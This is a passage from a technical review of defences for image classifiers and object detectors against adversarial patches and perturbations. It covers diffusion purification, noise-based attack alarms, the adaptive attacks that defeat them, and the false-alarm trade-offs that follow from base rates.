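DiffPure was designed for faint changes to the whole image. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *DiffPAD* that such purifiers work less well against patches, and that relying on the randomness of diffusion to break up a patch is inefficient. This fits the earlier finding that Gaussian noise left a patch's effect on YOLOv3 intact. Their method shrinks the image and uses a diffusion model to enlarge it again, which changes the patch more than its surroundings. It then masks the region that changed most and fills it in. They tested it on image classifiers and face recognition.

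Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DisPatch*, applied a similar idea to detectors. Their defence

1. divides the image into a 32-by-32 chequerboard;
2. erases the white squares and has a diffusion model fill them in from the black ones, then does the reverse;
3. joins the two sets of new squares into a fully regenerated image;
4. measures how much each pixel changed and sorts the pixels into two groups, large changes and small ones;
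5. replaces the pixels that changed a lot and keeps the original values of the rest.

The table shows the results for YOLOv3 on photographs of people, with mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Images | No defence | DisPatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| Printable patch | 49.8% | 90.3% |
| Patch that looks like a natural picture | 70.7% | 84.0% |
| Clothing texture | 74.7% | 87.3% |

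By this measure, the defence does not reduce performance on clean images. Ma and colleagues suggest that regeneration makes the pictures more like COCO, the dataset used to train both YOLOv3 and the diffusion model. That advantage may disappear with cameras whose pictures don't resemble COCO's. Average recall on clean images, which also counts stricter IoU thresholds, fell slightly, from 69.5% to 68.0%.

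The defence also worked on video of a person wearing a printed patch. Indoors, the patch hid the person from YOLOv3 in 99% of frames without the defence and 20% with it. Ma and colleagues also report strong robustness against adaptive attacks, but the history of DiffPure suggests waiting for other researchers to attack the defence before trusting that result.

DisPatch succeeds by replacing the patch, whereas DiffPure dilutes the perturbation with noise and keeps the rest of the image. DisPatch's results are therefore weak evidence about faint perturbations, which leave no single region to replace. *ODPure* (2026) is also indirect evidence. It purifies images that contain a backdoor trigger, a pattern that an attacker has trained the detector to respond to. For one such attack on PASCAL VOC, it raised YOLO's mAP from 8.2% to 80.5%, above the clean figure of 76.4%. No published study seems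 to have tested diffusion purification on a detector under TOG or a similar whole-image attack.

### Why detectors are harder to restore images for

A classifier needs only enough of the picture to recognise its main subject. If a generator adds some leaves to the background, the label "dog" doesn't change. A detector also searches the background for objects, so a shape added there can produce a false box.

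Small objects are at the greatest risk because the noise can completely hide something like a distant car. The generator then fills the gap with the most probable content, which for a small patch of road is more road. It may produce a sharp, realistic picture with the car missing, and no later stage can detect the omission. This is worse for the defender than blur or leftover noise, which leave at least a faint trace of the object.

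Box edges are also easy to damage. On a small object, a shift of a few pixels can lower the box's IoU below 0.75 without changing its label. The YOLOv5 autoencoder's loss at that threshold and DisPatch's small loss of average recall are both consistent with this.

The clearest obstacle is processing time, which Nie and colleagues measured at 0.06 seconds per ImageNet image without DiffPure and 11 to 17 seconds with it. Much of the later work has aimed to reduce this time. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) trains a purifier that needs only one step. Against an attack aimed at diffusion purifiers, a vision transformer using it reached 34.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 16.6% using DiffPure.

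| Purifier | Image | Time per image | Frames that pass at 30 a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.1 to 0.15 | ImageNet | 11–17 s | 330–510 |
| DisPatch | 512 × 512 | 0.32 s | 10 |
| One-step purifier | ImageNet | 0.1 s | 3 |
| One-step purifier | 1,024 × 1,024 | 0.5 s | 15 |

These times come from different data-centre GPUs, so they are only roughly comparable, but all are too slow for real-time video. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the time diffusion purification takes depends largely on image resolution. This is a problem for detectors, which need high resolution to find small objects. Ma and colleagues chose 512 by 512 as a compromise, because 256 by 256 might harm detection and 1,024 by 1,024 would take longer.

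Smaller devices need methods that require less computation. *LightPure* (2024) ran a purifier on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras, with about a tenth of the delay of earlier diffusion methods. Its tests used small images of single objects and traffic signs.

A defender may not need to restore the picture to counter a patch. NutNet, mentioned earlier, removes blocks of the image that its autoencoder can't reproduce well. In their benchmark of patch defences, Zheng and colleagues found it the most effective before attackers adapted and among the fastest. Against the printable patch on YOLOv3, Ma and colleagues measured an mAP of 80.8% with NutNet and 90.3% with DisPatch. An operator with live video might accept the lower mAP in exchange for speed, but the slower DisPatch could suit someone searching recorded footage.

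## Using noise to flag an attacked image

A defender can also use noise only to decide whether to trust an image. The model runs on the original image and on one or more noisy copies, and the system raises an alarm if the outputs disagree too much. If there is no alarm, it returns the output for the original image, so the noise doesn't remove any true detections. The drawbacks are extra model runs and false alarms.

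Victorica (2025), in *Saliuitl*, argues that defences against adversarial patches should have a separate step for detecting attacks. Most images are probably not attacked, but existing defences run their whole recovery procedure on every image, which takes time and may worsen results on clean ones.

### How much noise shrinks the label's lead

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built an alarm of this kind for classifiers. A classifier computes a raw score for each label and picks the highest. The test takes the winning label's lead over every other label z and measures how much of it disappears under noise:

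shrinkage(z) = average over many draws of n of [ lead(x, z) − lead(x + n, z) ]

Noise also shrinks the predicted label's lead over other labels on clean images, by an amount that depends on the two labels being compared. The test therefore takes the shrinkage measured for each pair, subtracts the average for that pair on clean images, and divides by the standard deviation on clean images. It flags the image if the result for any pair exceeds a threshold.

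Roth and colleagues found that noise moved the scores of attacked images back towards the right label, but on average not far enough for the classifier to choose it. They concluded that plain noise works poorly for correcting the label but is useful for detecting the attack.

They tested the alarm against PGD attacks computed on the undefended model that changed each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet.

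| Classifier | Images | Clean images flagged | Attacked images flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| Seven-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| Inception v3 | ImageNet | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 0.3% | 99.9% |

The shrinkage also helps identify the original label, since that label usually gains the most under noise. A small additional classifier trained on these figures raised the WideResNet's accuracy on attacked images from 2.6% to 92.7%, while its accuracy on clean images fell only from 96.2% to 96.0%.

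Roth and colleagues then tested their method against an attacker who knew about the noise and averaged the gradient over 100 noisy copies of the image at each step, as in EOT. Their method still flagged 71.4% of the attacks on the WideResNet, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%.

### Adding a check on the distance to the boundary

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) used a simpler noise check. It adds a single draw of noise to the image and sums the absolute changes in the class probabilities. If noise changes a two-label classifier's probabilities from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the total is 0.6. The noise had a σ of 25.5 (0.1) on ImageNet but only 2.6 (0.01) on CIFAR-10, because the CIFAR-10 network tolerated noise much less well.

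On ImageNet, this check separated clean images from attacked ones perfectly when the attacker ignored it. Yu and colleagues warned that the check fails when used alone against an attacker who adds the expected change in the classifier's output under noise to the attack's loss. After about 100 steps of this attack, the output was as stable under noise for attacked images as for clean ones.

An attack can make an image withstand random noise by pushing it deep into the wrong class's region. Clean images also withstand random noise, but they are rarely so far from a decision boundary, so a short computed perturbation is enough to change their label. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second check, which runs a gradient attack on the incoming image and counts the steps until the label changes. The detector flags an image if it is too sensitive to noise or takes too many steps to change label.

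When perturbations were limited to about 8 grey levels (0.03), the combined alarm caught 97.6% of PGD attacks by an attacker who knew the classifier but not the alarm, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. When the attacker knew both and the limit was 25.5 grey levels, the alarm caught at least 49% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 20%. At that 20% rate, the noise check alone caught as few as 6.6% of the same attacks, so in the worst case it flagged clean images about three times as often as attacked ones.

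The extra check is also expensive. The noise check took 0.07 seconds per clean ImageNet image, and the full alarm took about 5 seconds.

### Attacks that imitate clean images

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* defeated both alarms completely. It explains why averaging over noise had not been enough against Roth and colleagues' test. The test measures the lead without noise minus the average lead with noise, so an image can fail because its lead is fragile or because it started out abnormally large. Some invented numbers show the difference:

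| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Shrinkage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Attack that stops at the boundary | 1 | −5 | 6 |
| PGD averaged over noise | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Attack that copies a clean image's scores | 10 | 9 | 1 |

PGD with EOT makes the label hold up well under noise, but it keeps raising the lead far beyond that of any ordinary image, and the excess gives it away. The successful attack instead picks a clean image from another class and adjusts the attacked image until its raw scores match:

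minimise ‖ scores(x + δ) − scores(clean image of another class) ‖²

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8, this attack fooled the classifier every time, and the alarm caught only 17% of the attacks. Using ten kinds of noise instead of one lowered the detection rate to 10%, because the defender had to loosen each threshold to keep the false-alarm rate down. When the attacker also averaged the matching objective over noisy copies, the alarm caught none of the attacks.

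Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently found much the same attack. Their attack makes an image's scores match the average for clean images in the target class, with and without noise. They also replaced Roth and colleagues' thresholds with a small neural network trained to recognise attacked images from the same scores. The table gives the share of attacks caught on CIFAR-10 at a false-alarm rate of 5%, with noise of σ ≈ 13.

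| Attack | Roth and colleagues' test | Trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini–Wagner loss | 99.9% | 100% |
| The same, averaged over noisy copies | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Imitation of clean scores | 2.2% | 1.6% |

Training the network on the imitations raised its catch rate to 62.7%, but an attack targeting the new network lowered the rate to 1.7%. After repeated rounds of attack and retraining, the final version had a catch rate of 2.9%. Every alarm that a targeted attack defeated flagged attacked images less often than clean ones.

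Yu and colleagues' combined alarm needed a different attack, because an image had to be stable under noise and close to a boundary at the same time. The attacker

1. runs PGD for 100 steps to get an image with a confident wrong label;
2. blends that image with the original;
3. moves the blend towards the boundary if it is stable but too far away, and away from the boundary if noise disturbs it too easily;
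4. repeats the adjustment as a binary search until the image passes both checks.

This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet without triggering the detector once. The linear model suggests why an attacker can satisfy both checks, which Yu and colleagues had expected to conflict. At σ = 32, an image that lies 0.25 of a grey level per value past the boundary keeps its label in 99.9% of noise draws. It is both stable and close to the boundary, like a clean image on the other side.

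The alarm may have been weaker than necessary because its step-counting code left out the sign operation that PGD normally uses. This made the count depend on gradient size as well as distance. *On Adaptive Attacks* suggests that the standard version would probably have worked better, but the paper did not test it.

These attacks all require access to the model. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) discusses whether an attacker who does not know the type of test could still get past Roth and colleagues' alarm by sending queries. The queries would probably set off many alarms, which an operator could use to block the attacker.

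### Comparing boxes instead of labels

An alarm for an object detector has to compare two sets of boxes. It can match each box from the original image with the closest box from the noisy copy, then look for low overlap, changed labels and unmatched boxes. It can also use candidate boxes below the confidence threshold. If noise raises the score of a person hidden by the attack from 0.05 to 0.2, the detector still doesn't report the person, but the change could trigger the alarm.

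*Evaluating Noise-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Zhen, 2026), a master's project at San José State University, compares four kinds of noise for flagging and countering adversarial patches. They are Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel value by a random factor, and Poisson noise, which imitates the random arrival of light at a camera sensor. Zhen added each kind to clean and attacked images and measured the effect on the bounding boxes with four versions of intersection over union (IoU).

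Ordinary IoU is zero for any two boxes that don't overlap, however far apart they are. Generalised IoU (GIoU) subtracts the share of the smallest enclosing box that neither box covers. Distance IoU (DIoU) subtracts the squared distance between the two centres, divided by the squared diagonal of the enclosing box. Complete IoU (CIoU) also penalises a difference in shape. For two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, where CIoU equals DIoU, the values are:

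| Sideways shift | IoU | GIoU | DIoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 pixels | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 150 pixels | 0 | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| 200 pixels | 0 | −0.33 | −0.40 |

Gaussian noise had the highest recall and the highest accuracy by ordinary IoU, but a denoiser did better when the boxes had to be more precise. Zhen concludes that using noise to identify attacks takes little computation and that denoisers are better for recovering the correct output.

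That division of labour is sensible because an alarm needs only a measurable change, while recovery needs the right boxes. But even the best kind of noise may miss many attacks or raise too many false alarms. In the 2020 patch experiment, noise barely changed YOLOv3's confidence on the training images, with or without the patch, so an alarm would have very little change to detect. Blur raised mean confidence by 0.640 on the patched test images, and McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser suggested using the change after blurring as an alarm.

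### An alarm without added noise

In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection*, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) look for contradictions within a single run of the detector. Their detector gives each class a codeword of zeros and ones and predicts each position separately, whereas an ordinary detector has one output per class. They chose the codewords so that any two differ in half of their positions.

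With four classes, the codewords could be 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001. An output of 1010 exactly matches the second class. If the network outputs 1110, which fits no class or mixture of classes, the decoder finds the closest valid set of probabilities, here one third for each of the first three classes, and records how far the output was from it.

Objects in clean images also produce contradictions when the detector's confidence is low. A small additional network, trained only on clean images, therefore predicts how much contradiction is normal at a given confidence, and departures from that level trigger the alarm.

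Görnhardt and colleagues tested this on Faster R-CNN with PASCAL VOC images, TOG attacks and random noise, at average strengths from 0.25 to 16 grey levels. They compared it with feature squeezing, which runs the detector on the original image and two simplified versions of it. The table gives the chance that an altered image gets a higher alarm score than a clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

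| Change to the image | Coded outputs, one run | Feature squeezing, three runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabrication attack | 94.7% | 82.1% |
| Mislabelling attack | 93.8% | 80.9% |
| Vanishing attack | 70.6% | 83.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 50.2% | 34.6% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 51.2% | 63.4% |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the coded outputs caught over 80% of fabrication and mislabelling attacks but only 1.7% of vanishing attacks, which hide objects such as pedestrians or stop signs. Strong vanishing attacks make the detector predict only background with high confidence, which leaves few contradictions to find.

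Gaussian noise is just as hard to detect. Up to σ = 2 it did not reduce the detector's accuracy, so there was little reason for an alarm. Stronger noise did reduce accuracy, yet even at σ = 16 the score for flagging it was only 51.1%. Ordinary camera noise should therefore cause few extra false alarms, but the alarm also gives no warning when noise makes the detector miss objects.

The method needs almost no extra computation and lowers clean AP only from 41.0% to 40.4%, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. But the defender has to retrain the detector, and on COCO the chance of ranking a fabrication attack above a clean image fell to 75.1%. The attacks also were not designed to keep the codewords consistent. Every step of the decoding is differentiable, so an attacker could add a penalty for inconsistency to the loss, as attackers did with the noise tests.

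### When most alarms are false

Even a very accurate alarm is usually wrong if attacks are rare. Suppose it catches 99% of attacked images and flags 1% of clean ones, roughly as in Roth and colleagues' first tests, and that one image in 10,000 is under attack. Among a million images,

- 100 are attacked, and the alarm flags 99 of them;
- 999,900 are clean, and the alarm flags 9,999 of them.

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real. For half the alarms to be real, one image in 100 would have to be attacked. A camera that records 30 clean images a second would set off an average of 18 false alarms a minute.

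False alarms on 1% of clean images would be intolerable if each one stopped a car or called a guard, but could be acceptable if each only started a slower defence. DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image, so running it on 1% of clean images adds an average of about 3 milliseconds per image, although each flagged image is still delayed by the full 0.32 seconds. The slower defence also has to work, and Zheng and colleagues found that average precision on the attacked objects is a better guide to a defence's performance than its accuracy in locating patches.

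An alarm can also make a harmful defence worth using. In the earlier break-even example, noise lost 5 detections per hundred objects on clean images and regained 20 on attacked ones, so it paid only if more than 20% of images were under attack. If the system uses the noisy output only after an alarm, with the same losses and gains on flagged images, the break-even share becomes

(0.01 × 5) / (0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 20) ≈ 0.25%

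This advantage holds only if the attacker doesn't know about the alarm. If an adaptive attack lowers the catch rate to 2% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the break-even share rises to 38%, nearly twice as high as without an alarm.
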